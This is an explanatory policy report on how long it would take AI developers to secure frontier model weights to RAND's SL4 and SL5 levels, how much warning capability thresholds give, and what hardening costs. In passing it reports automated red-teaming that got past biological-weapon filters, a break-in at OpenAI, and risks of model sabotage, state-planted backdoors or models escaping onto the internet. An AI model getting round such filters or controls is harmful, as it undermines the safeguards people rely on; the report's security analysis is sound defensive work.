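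New security features in chips depend on the chipmaker's schedule. A developer that requests a feature after the maker has fixed the design has to wait for a later generation. The maker may also refuse if few other customers want the feature, so part of the delay is commercial. Several large buyers asking together could get a feature into the next design when one buyer could not.

Trusted supply chains take the longest to define, because a company can always trace its parts back to one more supplier. A developer can list its direct suppliers and inspect new equipment within months. Finding a second maker for a part that only one company produces may take years, and the most advanced chips may not have one. Thiergart therefore preferred designs that stay secure even if some parts are untrustworthy.

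Most published estimates are for SL5, so the time needed for SL4 is harder to judge. RAND's recommendations for SL4 include building critical protections into hardware, and in 2024 RAND thought confidential computing was feasible in the near term. A developer may be able to reach SL4 well before SL5 if suitable chips are already on sale, but the two may take almost equally long if it has to wait for a new generation of chips.

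| Upgrade | Time | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's containment changes after the September pause | Less than two months | Dates that OpenAI published |
| ASL-3 at Anthropic | 20 months | Public dates; the shortest possible time is unknown |
| Anthropic's company-wide hardening | At least 14 months | A plan in Anthropic's roadmap |
| Very large ordinary data centre | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | Epoch AI's satellite images and permits |
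| Protection from states through Nevo's sprint | 2 to 3 years | Proposal |
| SL5, according to the SL5 Task Force | 3 to 5 years from March 2025, then up to six months to activate | Target |
| Research and development for SL5 | Up to 5 years | Expert guess from 2024 |

Past progress is a poor guide to how quickly security could be upgraded, because the companies have not worked on it as fast as they could. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies "could do a lot more" and that the government should require it. She sees a mismatch between the dangers they describe and what they spend on defending against them. If she is right, more money and staff would cut some of the years from these estimates. Extra money would help less with the remaining years, which go to construction, manufacturing and unsolved research.

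### Anthropic's trial of isolated working

Isolated networks would change researchers' work more than any other part of SL5, and Anthropic is the first frontier developer to publish an account of trying them. On 2 April 2026 it announced that it had chosen two ambitious security projects, one of which was to build a mock research environment with extreme security.

On 5 May, after initial discussions, Anthropic wrote that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It kept the project but postponed the first stage from mid-May to the end of September, and moved staff to company-wide hardening, which it expected to bring larger benefits sooner.

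This doubt conflicts with Thiergart's 2025 call for new infrastructure within one to two years. But two years from May 2026 is May 2028, so the doubt is compatible with the Task Force's current target of 2028 or 2029. Anthropic may have agreed that the work would take that long and concluded that other measures would do more good in the meantime.

On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had broadly completed the first stage. It had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure as they would look under extreme security, and had studied the systems that would take longest to change. Most of the effort went into test environments where staff did real kinds of work to see how much productivity they would lose. Anthropic also listed the controls it would need and began installing them in its working systems.

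The prototype did not include matching physical security. Anthropic wrote that it had prioritised other work over those controls. A test of this kind can reveal that a training program breaks without the internet, or that engineers lose an hour whenever they need a new software package, but not how long shielded rooms take to build or whether researchers would tolerate working in them. Anthropic also published no figures for the productivity loss, so outsiders cannot use the trial to estimate how much isolation slows work.

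Anthropic did not say in October whether it still held its doubt from May, but it did say that it planned to put systems for running finished models into isolated environments in the near future. These systems are the easiest to isolate because their software changes less often and they can run with few connections. Building an isolated site for researchers who train new models is much harder, because they constantly try new code and move large amounts of data. Isolating the systems that run finished models would therefore not show that an isolated site for researchers was close.

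The second project moved faster because it was mostly software. Anthropic built a tool that checks whether a model's outputs come from the intended weights, which could expose an attacker who had swapped or altered the model. The company went from choosing the project to running a prototype on systems that serve customers in about six months. To make the tool work, engineers added cryptographic signatures to all tokens that pass between the company's internal systems. The signatures have so far revealed one very rare, harmless error.

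### What can happen at the same time

A developer can shorten the total time by working on several parts at once. Builders can put up a data centre while investigators vet staff, a chip maker designs new chips and engineers adapt software to run without the internet. But a room's shielding can't be tested until the room is finished, and a full rehearsal can't start until the building, chips, software and vetted staff are all ready.

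Suppose that construction takes 30 months, chips 28, software 18 and vetting 14, and that a final joint test takes four months. These figures are invented. If the developer did everything in sequence, it would need

30 + 28 + 18 + 14 + 4 = 94 months.

If the first four tasks run side by side, only the longest of them counts, and the total is

30 + 4 = 34 months.

In this example, halving the time for software doesn't let the developer finish any sooner, because the building still takes 30 months. Finishing the building six months early saves only two months, because the developer then has to wait for the chips. A manager who wants an earlier finish therefore has to keep track of which task is longest.

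In real projects, work on one part can change the requirements for another. If the new chips give off more heat than expected, the shielded racks may need a new cooling system. If tests show that researchers must move more data than planned, the network needs a different design. Prototypes reduce this risk by revealing these problems before construction. Anthropic's study of its slowest systems has the same purpose.

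Different tasks can also need the same people. Anthropic could in principle have built its isolated prototype and hardened the rest of the company at the same time, but it delayed one by four and a half months to speed up the other. Few security engineers understand both AI research and state attackers, so until a developer hires or trains more of them, it will have to do some tasks in sequence that could otherwise run in parallel.

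### Whether AI can shorten the work

The 2024 estimates assumed that humans would do most of the engineering. AI now does a growing share of that work, so a developer could argue that it can start upgrades later and use AI to make up the lost time.

Anthropic has published an example of the speed-up. Between April and September 2026, it paid outsiders to find ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It then compared their best results with those of an automated attacker on the same eight questions and three generations of filters. The automated attacker beat the best human result in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human searches had lasted weeks to months. Even compared with a two-week search, 48 hours is seven times faster.

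If engineers find the faults in two days, they can repeat the cycle of building, testing and rebuilding that Aschenbrenner described many more times in a year. But the result concerns filters on text, which an automated system can attack thousands of times at little cost. An attack on a network is harder to repeat safely, and an attack on a guarded building needs people and equipment. Engineers also have to repair the faults that AI finds and check that the repairs don't cause new ones.

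The overall effect depends on how much of the work AI can do. Let T be the original time when steps follow one another, f the share of it that AI can speed up, and s how many times faster AI makes that share. The new time is

T × (1 − f + f ÷ s).

If research and software engineering take up 60 per cent of a five-year project, and AI makes that part four times faster, the project takes 33 months instead of 60. Even if AI made that part instantaneous, the project would still take 24 months, because the other 40 per cent is construction, manufacturing and vetting. Nobody has published a reliable value for SL5 of f, the share of time spent on research and software engineering. Ladish's five-year estimate was mainly for research and development, so f could be high and the estimate may now be too long.

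AI can also speed up parts of some of the physical work. It can help engineers design and check a chip, plan a building or search a supplier's records for signs of foreign control, but a factory still has to make the chips and builders still have to finish the rooms. AI can also watch for suspicious behaviour by staff, as Anthropic intends, which lets a company rely less on trust it has not had time to build.

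Attackers have the same AI tools as defenders. Three Hacktron researchers broke into OpenAI using a model that an OpenAI rival sold to the public. If AI halves the time a defender needs to finish an upgrade but also lets a smaller team defeat it, the developer may need a higher level of security than it planned for. Cheap AI labour also lets attackers do more with the budgets assumed in RAND's 2024 security levels.

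AI help with security upgrades may also come too late. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027, but its company-wide security hardening isn't due until July 2027. The model best able to do the remaining security engineering may be the one that most needs protection, and its weights would still be exposed while it did that work.

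A developer that expects rapid help from AI therefore has reason to order the physical parts first. Better models may let it catch up if it leaves some of the software until later, but if it delays the buildings and chips, it will still have to wait for them once those models arrive.

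## How much warning a threshold gives, and whether it is enough

A developer can finish even a slow security upgrade in time if it learns early enough that a dangerous model is coming. Supporters of capability triggers rely on tests, safety margins and forecasts for this warning. Anthropic's experience since 2023 suggests that none of these reliably gives years of warning, and the threshold that requires the strongest security may be only months away.

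### How a trigger is meant to give notice

Staff can only test a model that already exists, so a test gives no advance warning about that model. The warning has to come from the gap between an early threshold and the dangerous level of capability.

A developer doesn't get the benefit of the whole margin, because it tests only at intervals. In the worst case, a model passes the early mark the day after a test and nobody notices until the next one. Staff then need time to run the new tests and agree on what the results mean. If M is the margin in months, I the interval between tests and D the time it takes to run and interpret them, the shortest warning is

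M − I − D.

The sixfold margin in Anthropic's first policy would last just over nine months at tenfold growth a year. With tests every three months and one month to interpret them, a developer would have at least five months' warning. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months, or a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) if that came sooner. Under the three-month rule, its teams had prioritized frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. More thorough tests are more reliable, but with a six-month interval the same margin would give only about two months' warning.

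Forecasts can give more notice because they can be made before a model exists, but a company that schedules its upgrades by forecast is in effect following a calendar.

### Margins that nobody can measure

In the same revision, Anthropic replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's results. When it reviewed the policy's first year, it had found that the tests in one domain were never designed to establish the margin, because staff could not confidently predict one with the available methods. They had used observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

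The review also found that some tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Without these, a test can underestimate what a determined thief could do with the model and so trigger the security upgrade too late. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

Measuring ability in working time looks more promising, because a developer can convert the result into months. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete about half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. The previous version of the measure, which used a somewhat different set of tasks, gave 109 days for the same period. A fourfold margin is two doublings, so it lasts 178 days on the newer estimate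 and 218 on the older one, a 40-day difference due to the change of tasks alone.

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 89 days, a fourfold margin in task length would give roughly the six months that the SL5 Task Force allows for activation. A 30-month upgrade would need a margin of about 1,200 times, because task length would double just over ten times in that period. If the dangerous model is one that can do a month's work, or 160 hours, the developer would have to set the trigger at tasks that take a person about eight minutes. Frontier models passed that mark long ago, so a capability trigger with an adequate margin for this upgrade would already have gone off.

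### Tests that cannot settle the question

The quick tests in Karnofsky's scheme are easier than the real task, so a poor score suggests that a model can't do the task, but a good score is little evidence that it can. By February 2026, Anthropic's models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests that staff could run quickly and easily. Anthropic could no longer use those tests to argue that a model's risk was low, but passing them wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

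Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous too. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. If a trial takes nine months and a new model comes out every three, the results apply to a model three generations old. A clear finding of danger would still be useful, since newer models are probably at least as capable, but a finding of safety would be weak evidence about the model the developer now has to protect.

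Harder tests are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt every task, to provide a human baseline, would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. A large developer can afford that, but it is a serious expense for the outside organisations that check developers' claims. Most tasks behind METR's original time-horizon estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

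Anthropic with Opus 4 and OpenAI with Astra dealt with the ambiguity by upgrading once they could no longer rule out the danger. That works less well for upgrades that need other people's money or consent. Anthropic had hoped to use its thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, but found it hard to make a strong case when it was uncertain itself. A developer that needs help from intelligence agencies to reach SL5 could have the same difficulty.

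### The clock starts inside the company

The public usually learns what a model can do when it is released, but the exposure gap begins when the first sufficiently capable copy exists. The first public sign that OpenAI's Astra might be dangerous came from tests of Astra itself, 25 days before OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. If the Critical threshold had required a new kind of data centre, the gap would have opened before the first announcement and lasted for years. OpenAI may have seen earlier signs that it did not publish, but outsiders had no advance warning.

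The period before release matters most for a model that can do AI research, because its developer may prefer to use it privately for months.

Anthropic's current policy covers part of this period. The company's regular Risk Reports must include any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, either from automated research or from serious misbehaviour by the model, it must also publish an analysis within 30 days. Outsiders would learn of such a model sooner than if they had to wait for its release. But the 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, which it can only do once the model exists. A government that waited for this notice before starting a two-year construction project would finish at least two years after the model came into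 existence.

### What counts as automated AI research

Anthropic last revised its definition of the automated AI research threshold in July 2026. A developer meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if overall AI progress has doubled in speed, automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

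Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, which multiplies the effective scale of training by nine. At double speed, it would grow by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a year. This is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress. Anthropic compares the new pace both with the pace it would have expected without significant help from AI and with the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

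Both parts of the definition require judgement. No company will stop its researchers' work to test whether its models can replace them. A change in the speed of progress takes months to show up, and by then the models that caused it already exist. The policy lets Anthropic act when it expects a doubling, which helps, but the trigger then depends on a forecast. Anthropic clarified the definition in April and revised it again in July, when it wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

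Anthropic had similar trouble with an earlier, lower threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but said ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

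The July revision makes the definition less useful for timing security upgrades. Under the revised text, the doubling test is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but something else, such as a shortage of chips, keeps overall progress constant or slows it. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but the value of stolen weights depends on what limits the thief's own progress. A state with plenty of chips and too few good researchers might gain more from such a model than Anthropic does.

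For this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but does not promise to reach that level alone. If SL4 is enough, developers may need less lead time than they would for SL5. Anthropic also suggests adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and call for lighter safeguards. These could give developers the early warning they need for slow upgrades.

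### How close the threshold is

Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly reach this level as soon as early 2027, but it doesn't say which date it considers most likely. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues quoted a slightly longer estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the September edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company is making strong progress. The system would work under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet this goal without reaching Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI has already met its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

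By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures running time, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of research output. An agent can run all day without producing anything useful. People still set the research priorities. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

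The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured where the agents do well and badly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results, which are OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
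| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Agents that fail at about two thirds of the longer tasks cannot replace a research staff, but their success rate on those tasks nearly tripled in seven months. If it kept rising by the same number of points a month, it would reach 90 per cent in spring 2028. This projection is very rough, because researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, as OpenAI cautioned, and a research programme involves much more than a series of half-day tasks.

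Other forecasts put the threshold later. *Recursive self-improvement* summarises an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who sees a more than 60 per cent chance that AI will be able to train its own successor without human involvement before the end of 2028. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from February 2026, says the current pace suggests a median of three years to AGI, or early 2029. The post also expects progress in time horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

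Recent progress in coding may not carry over to research as a whole. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures, but those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It takes longer to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing, so AI may be slower to learn how to choose one.

Recently, however, forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member abandoned a January 2026 prediction about the end of the year because of results that came out in February. The author no longer thought it plausible that, after ten more months of progress, agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI can see unreleased models that independent forecasters cannot, but they also have a commercial interest in making their technology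 seem close to a breakthrough.

The next table compares these dates with an upgrade that starts from nothing in December 2026 and takes 30 months, finishing in June 2029.

| Source | What it describes | Date | Exposure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replaces or dramatically speeds up large teams of top researchers | Plausible as soon as early 2027 | Up to about 27 months |
| OpenAI | Automated researcher under human supervision | Goal of March 2028 | About 15 months |
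| Clark, in *Recursive self-improvement* | AI trains its own successor | More than 60% likely before the end of 2028 | At least 5 months if so |
| *METR time horizons now 10x year* | AGI | Median of early 2029 | About 4 months |

The four estimates are for different abilities, so their dates don't conflict, but none leaves enough time to complete the whole upgrade.

### A worked comparison of the three schedules

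The figures in this example are invented, though they resemble the estimates for SL5. A developer that has done nothing needs 24 months to prepare and then 6 months to activate the new security. A model that needs this security will exist in 6, 18 or 36 months. In the first version of the example, nobody recognises the danger until that model exists.

A developer that waits for the trigger starts the security upgrade when the model appears and finishes 30 months later, whatever the date. If the developer instead starts today on a fixed schedule, it finishes in month 30. The gap between the model's appearance and the completed upgrade is then 24 months if the model appears in month 6, 12 months if it appears in month 18, and zero if it appears in month 36.

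A developer that prepares early and activates at the trigger also starts today and completes its preparations in month 24. If the model exists by then, the developer activates at once and finishes in month 30, as it would on the fixed schedule. If the model appears in month 36, activation runs from month 36 to month 42, leaving a 6-month gap.

Suppose a credible sign arrives six months before the model. The developer that waits starts six months sooner, so its gap falls to 24 months. The sign does not change the fixed schedule. The developer that prepared early gains nothing if the model appears in month 6 or 18, because its preparations are still unfinished when the sign arrives. If the model appears in month 36, that developer starts activation in month 30 and finishes just in time.

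| Schedule | Warning | Gap if the model appears in month 6 | Month 18 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the trigger | None | 30 months | 30 | 30 |
| Fixed schedule from today | None | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Prepare early, activate at the trigger | None | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Wait for the trigger | 6 months | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Fixed schedule from today | 6 months | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Prepare early, activate at the trigger | 6 months | 24 | 12 | 0 |

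Three formulas give the same results. Let P be the preparation time, A the activation time, W the warning time, and T the time from today until the model exists. Any negative result counts as zero.

- Waiting for the trigger: P + A − W
- Fixed schedule: P + A − T
- Early preparation: P + A − T or A − W, whichever is larger

A developer that waits for the trigger before preparing needs 30 months' warning to avoid a gap, and current tests cannot provide nearly that much. A developer that has already prepared needs only six months' warning, which a fourfold margin in time horizon might provide. Early preparation therefore makes a capability trigger usable, because the warning only has to cover the activation time.

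Starting early makes the largest difference. If the model appears within two years, the fixed schedule and early preparation leave the same gap, and each month of delay in starting adds a month to it. The choice between them matters only if the model appears later. The fixed schedule would then put staff under the strictest rules sooner than necessary, while early preparation would rely on the developer to notice the sign and act on it.

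The result for early preparation depends heavily on the activation time, which nobody has tested at SL5. If activation takes 12 months instead of 6 and the warning is still 6 months, the gaps become:

| Schedule | Gap if the model appears in month 6 | Month 18 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the trigger | 30 months | 30 | 30 |
| Fixed schedule from today | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| Prepare early, activate at the trigger | 30 | 18 | 6 |

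Early preparation now leaves a gap even when the model is three years away, because the warning is shorter than the time needed to activate the security upgrades. A developer could close that gap by doing more of the work in advance or by activating the upgrades in response to a weaker warning sign.

The example treats security as either finished or absent, which makes developers that start early look worse than they are. A developer halfway through its upgrade may already have better chips and vetted staff, which make theft harder. A developer that waited for the trigger has none of these protections when its gap begins, so two 24-month gaps can carry quite different risks.

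### If the threshold is too close

If the model is six months away, all three schedules leave a gap of about two years or more. The developer then has to either delay the model or protect it with whatever security measures are available.

A small isolated site, like Nevo's prototypes, could protect the weights in the meantime. But the developer couldn't train a successor there, so it would be strongly tempted to move the weights back to its main systems.

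Slowing development gives the security work more time, and it helps more if developers do it well before the threshold. If a model is 18 months away, a fixed 30-month security schedule that started today would finish 12 months too late. Developing at half speed would move the model to month 36 and close that gap. If the model is six months away, half speed would move it only to month 12 and shorten the gap from 24 months to 18. Developers would have to delay that model by two years to close the gap completely.

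Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic has committed to delay its models in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, and it must delay until its own are at least as good. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless competitor, though Anthropic says it may pause in other circumstances. It also plans to publish options by 15 January 2027 for governments that want to control the pace of AI development. Anthropic estimates that a model could cross the threshold within weeks after that date.

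A pause meant to give a security team two more years would also have to limit the developer's training as a whole. When OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments in August, the computing power that went to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by a further 59 per cent within a week. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and the share that went to other models rose by 17 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop, according to OpenAI. The restriction held back the model OpenAI was worried about, but work on other models could still produce the methods for a model that crosses the next threshold, or even the model itself.

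## What early hardening costs, and what it buys

Starting early shortens the exposure gap, but a developer then pays for protection before anyone has shown that its models need it. Preparation, such as building secure sites, ordering special chips and vetting staff, costs mainly money. Working under the full security level slows research for as long as the rules apply.

### The price of preparing

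RAND has estimated the cost of a small secure site that runs finished models but does not train new ones. Its estimates are $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for an enterprise-scale version, as reported in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The best available figure for a full-scale site is Nevo's, at tens of billions of dollars, and even $20 billion is about 58 times RAND's highest estimate.

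Nevo's figure covers the whole site, but a developer needs data centres anyway, so hardening costs only the difference between a secure site and an ordinary one with the same computing power. If, hypothetically, the secure site costs $23 billion and the ordinary one $20 billion, hardening costs $3 billion. In the earlier example of preparing for SL5, preparation that cost $20 billion could never pay for itself. At $3 billion, it pays if the developer is at least 20 per cent likely to activate the full level when a model needs it. This assumes that the developer can use the site for ordinary work in the meantime, rather than leaving it idle and buying another.

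Some of the money may go on the wrong defences. The SL5 standard's limit on outgoing data, for example, gives less protection if models shrink. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expects frontier weights to reach 10 terabytes in April 2027 and shrink to 5 terabytes by December as algorithms improve. At a fixed limit, stealing them would then take half as long. The threat may change too. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the building rules for a site depend on whether its owner wants to stop only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of methods. A company that builds only to protect weights and keys may have to rebuild if it later worries about sabotage or the theft of methods.

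Developers can limit this waste by starting with things that will outlast a generation of chips, such as land, shielded rooms and a vetted workforce. They can also solve some hardware problems in software. On current chips, for example, an intruder may be able to combine several permitted operations to leak data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest running only fixed bundles of operations that engineers have checked for such leaks. This complicates the engineering but does not depend on a chipmaker's plans.

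### The price of working under the full level

Nobody has published a good measurement of how much SL5 would slow research. Anthropic studied the question with its isolated prototype but released no figures. If the slowdown were 20 per cent, a developer that worked under the full rules for two years would lose 4.8 months of progress, while one that activated them only for the last six months would lose 1.2. Fist and colleagues put the American lead over China in AI capabilities at about eight months, so losing 4.8 months would erase more than half of it if Chinese developers kept their pace.

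The slowdown would come from many small restrictions as well as the isolated network. Staff in protected areas could not make video calls, and visiting repair technicians would need an escort at all times. Employees at the third of the five levels and above would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the top level would also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company. The company would rescreen everyone every 13 to 18 months.

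Secret government programmes go further and show each person only the information their task requires. Thiergart expects this to impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on AI companies. Researchers who can't see one another's results may repeat failed experiments or miss a solution a colleague has already found.

Training across several sites would also become harder, because the sites would have to exchange large updates on encrypted drives. One speculative workaround, from Thiergart and colleagues, is for sites to run reinforcement learning separately and exchange updates once a day. A 90-day run would allow about 90 exchanges, whereas machines at one site can exchange updates after every step. If the method fails, the developer must fit the whole run into a single site and find enough electricity there. Fist and colleagues cite an Electric Power Research Institute projection that one training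 run could need 4 to 14 gigawatts by 2030, compared with the roughly one gigawatt that a large nuclear reactor produces.

The most serious drawback of early hardening may be that it makes staff harder to hire and keep. Thiergart says that an extremely high proportion of technical staff at American AI companies are not US citizens, and that the companies can't replace some of them. Thiergart's numbers are informal impressions, so they aren't a reliable count of how many people a citizenship rule would exclude. Even a rule that admits foreign nationals could drive people away if it subjects them to repeated investigations, and a rival with looser rules could hire them.

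Some of these burdens will ease if AI does more of the research. An AI agent doesn't need an escort and can work without the internet. The SL5 standard lets AI models run their own experiments in confined environments outside the weight enclaves, without a full human review of each piece of code. The limit on outgoing data would still constrain them, since every instruction they send out uses part of the allowance. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave, or sending out only high-level plans for less capable models to carry out. SL5 may therefore slow a largely automated laboratory less than it would slow today's researchers.

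### Why companies may spend too little

A company can lose money on security that is well worth the cost for society as a whole. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an American model to use in a war. The backdoor doesn't affect the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to defend against it.

Suppose hardening costs a company $5 billion and lowers the chance of a theft that would do $200 billion of damage by 20 percentage points. On average, hardening prevents $40 billion of harm. If the company would bear 10 per cent of the damage, it saves only $4 billion. It therefore loses $1 billion by hardening, although society gains $35 billion.

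Competition can stop companies from hardening even when each would gain if all of them did it. Imagine two companies, A and B, that can each save themselves $4 billion of losses by spending $3 billion on security. If only one hardens, it slows down and loses $6 billion in sales to the other. In billions of dollars, the results are:

| | B hardens | B does not harden |
|---|---|---|
| **A hardens** | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 5, B gains 6 |
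| **A does not harden** | A gains 6, B loses 5 | No change for either |

A is better off without the new security whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore stay exposed, although each would be $1 billion better off if both hardened.

A thief can also choose the easier target. If B has a similar model and weak security, A's expensive defences do little to keep that capability from a foreign state. A company that hardens its security alone therefore pays the full cost but provides only part of the public benefit.

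Security specialists seem to doubt that companies will solve this problem on their own. Dean reports a poll of 27 people at an AI security workshop in November 2024. Seventeen agreed that no AI company would voluntarily and successfully secure its weights to SL5 unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the US government helped. Five disagreed. The sample is small, and people who attend such workshops may be more worried than most.

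### Public money and common rules

A common standard removes the penalty for hardening first, at least among the companies it binds. In the two-company example, a rule requiring both to harden would leave each better off. Public money addresses the harm that companies do not bear. In the earlier example, a subsidy of just over $1 billion would be enough to change the company's decision.

The government also has equipment and knowledge that companies can't simply buy. Government contractors can use NSA-certified encryption devices, which meet a higher standard than the SL5 draft sets for private companies, and some contractors can get parts from the government's trusted chip suppliers. Nevo wants the government to help companies use its methods for making hardware tamper-resistant, some of which it has not shared because they are sensitive.

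Fist and colleagues recommend that the government build a prototype site at SL4 or SL5, perhaps with hardware contributed by AI companies and chipmakers. This would be a fairly safe investment because, even if automated AI research never arrives, agencies could use the site for sensitive work and for testing new models with less risk that one escapes onto the internet.

One objection is that taxpayers would pay to protect the property of very rich companies. Government ownership of the sites, which Nevo proposes, partly addresses this but heightens the worry that officials who decide where the most powerful models may run could favour some companies or take control of a model for their own purposes. Fist and colleagues support a larger government role but advise against creating any regulatory apparatus likely to be misused.

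Government control would not remove the danger from insiders either. At another workshop session in January 2025, Dean and colleagues polled ten people about a hypothetical US government project with 200 top AI researchers. The poll gave a 51 per cent chance that at least one of the researchers would be a foreign spy or under coercion, even if the project chose its staff to avoid this.

These objections apply mainly to sites that the government owns or runs. Public research funding and a common technical standard would leave companies in charge of their own models while reducing the cost and competitive penalty of hardening.

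### What rivals can learn without stealing weights

Even perfect protection for the weights would not stop a rival from learning from a model's answers. In distillation, a company sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and collects the answers, including any reasoning it can obtain. It then trains its own model, the student, to answer the same way. The student can pick up much of the teacher's skill at coding, mathematics or multi-step tasks.

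In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from these models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. Moonshot AI, for example, allegedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They also say that the companies use resellers to disguise who is sending the requests, and switch automatically to another route when an American company blocks them.

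The agencies also say that distillation greatly shortens development and lowers its cost. Some details of the advisory are doubtful. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

If rivals can learn so much from answers, protecting the weights may do less for the American lead than its supporters hope. Fist and colleagues cite a US industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the current lead of about eight. That figure may be too high, because American companies have an interest in attributing their rivals' progress to copying. But limits on outgoing data, one of the main defences against weight theft, would hardly affect distillation. At four bytes per token, 10 billion tokens take up 40 gigabytes. Under the limit of one gigabyte an hour in the earlier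 example, transferring them would take 40 hours, while transferring the 2-terabyte model would take 83 days.

Stealing a model's weights still gives an attacker much more than distilling the model does. A thief has the complete model at once, can retrain it, and can query it without limit or detection. A distiller has to train a student model on the original's answers, and a student much smaller than the original learns less from it. The developer can also close suspicious accounts or, as the agencies recommend, subtly alter the model's answers to make them less useful for training.

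The difference is greatest for a model that its developer doesn't sell. Outsiders can't distill a model they can't query, so stealing the weights is their most direct way to obtain its abilities. A developer may well keep a model that automates AI research private for months, and this is the kind of model that supporters of SL5 most want to protect. Distillation therefore limits what weight security can achieve for models already on sale, but it does little to justify leaving the most valuable internal models exposed.

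A bigger gap in the case for weight security is that it leaves out methods. RAND warns that losing methods could erase advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. Dean considers the theft of even one kilobyte of a company's most important recent findings a serious breach, whereas stealing the weights requires removing terabytes.

### Whether any security can stop a determined state

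Some critics think even the strongest security would fail. In December 2024, commenters on the forum post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?* argued about what "state-proof" should mean. One proposed that it should mean an 80 to 90 per cent chance that an attack among China's top three cyber priorities for the year would fail to steal the weights within two years.

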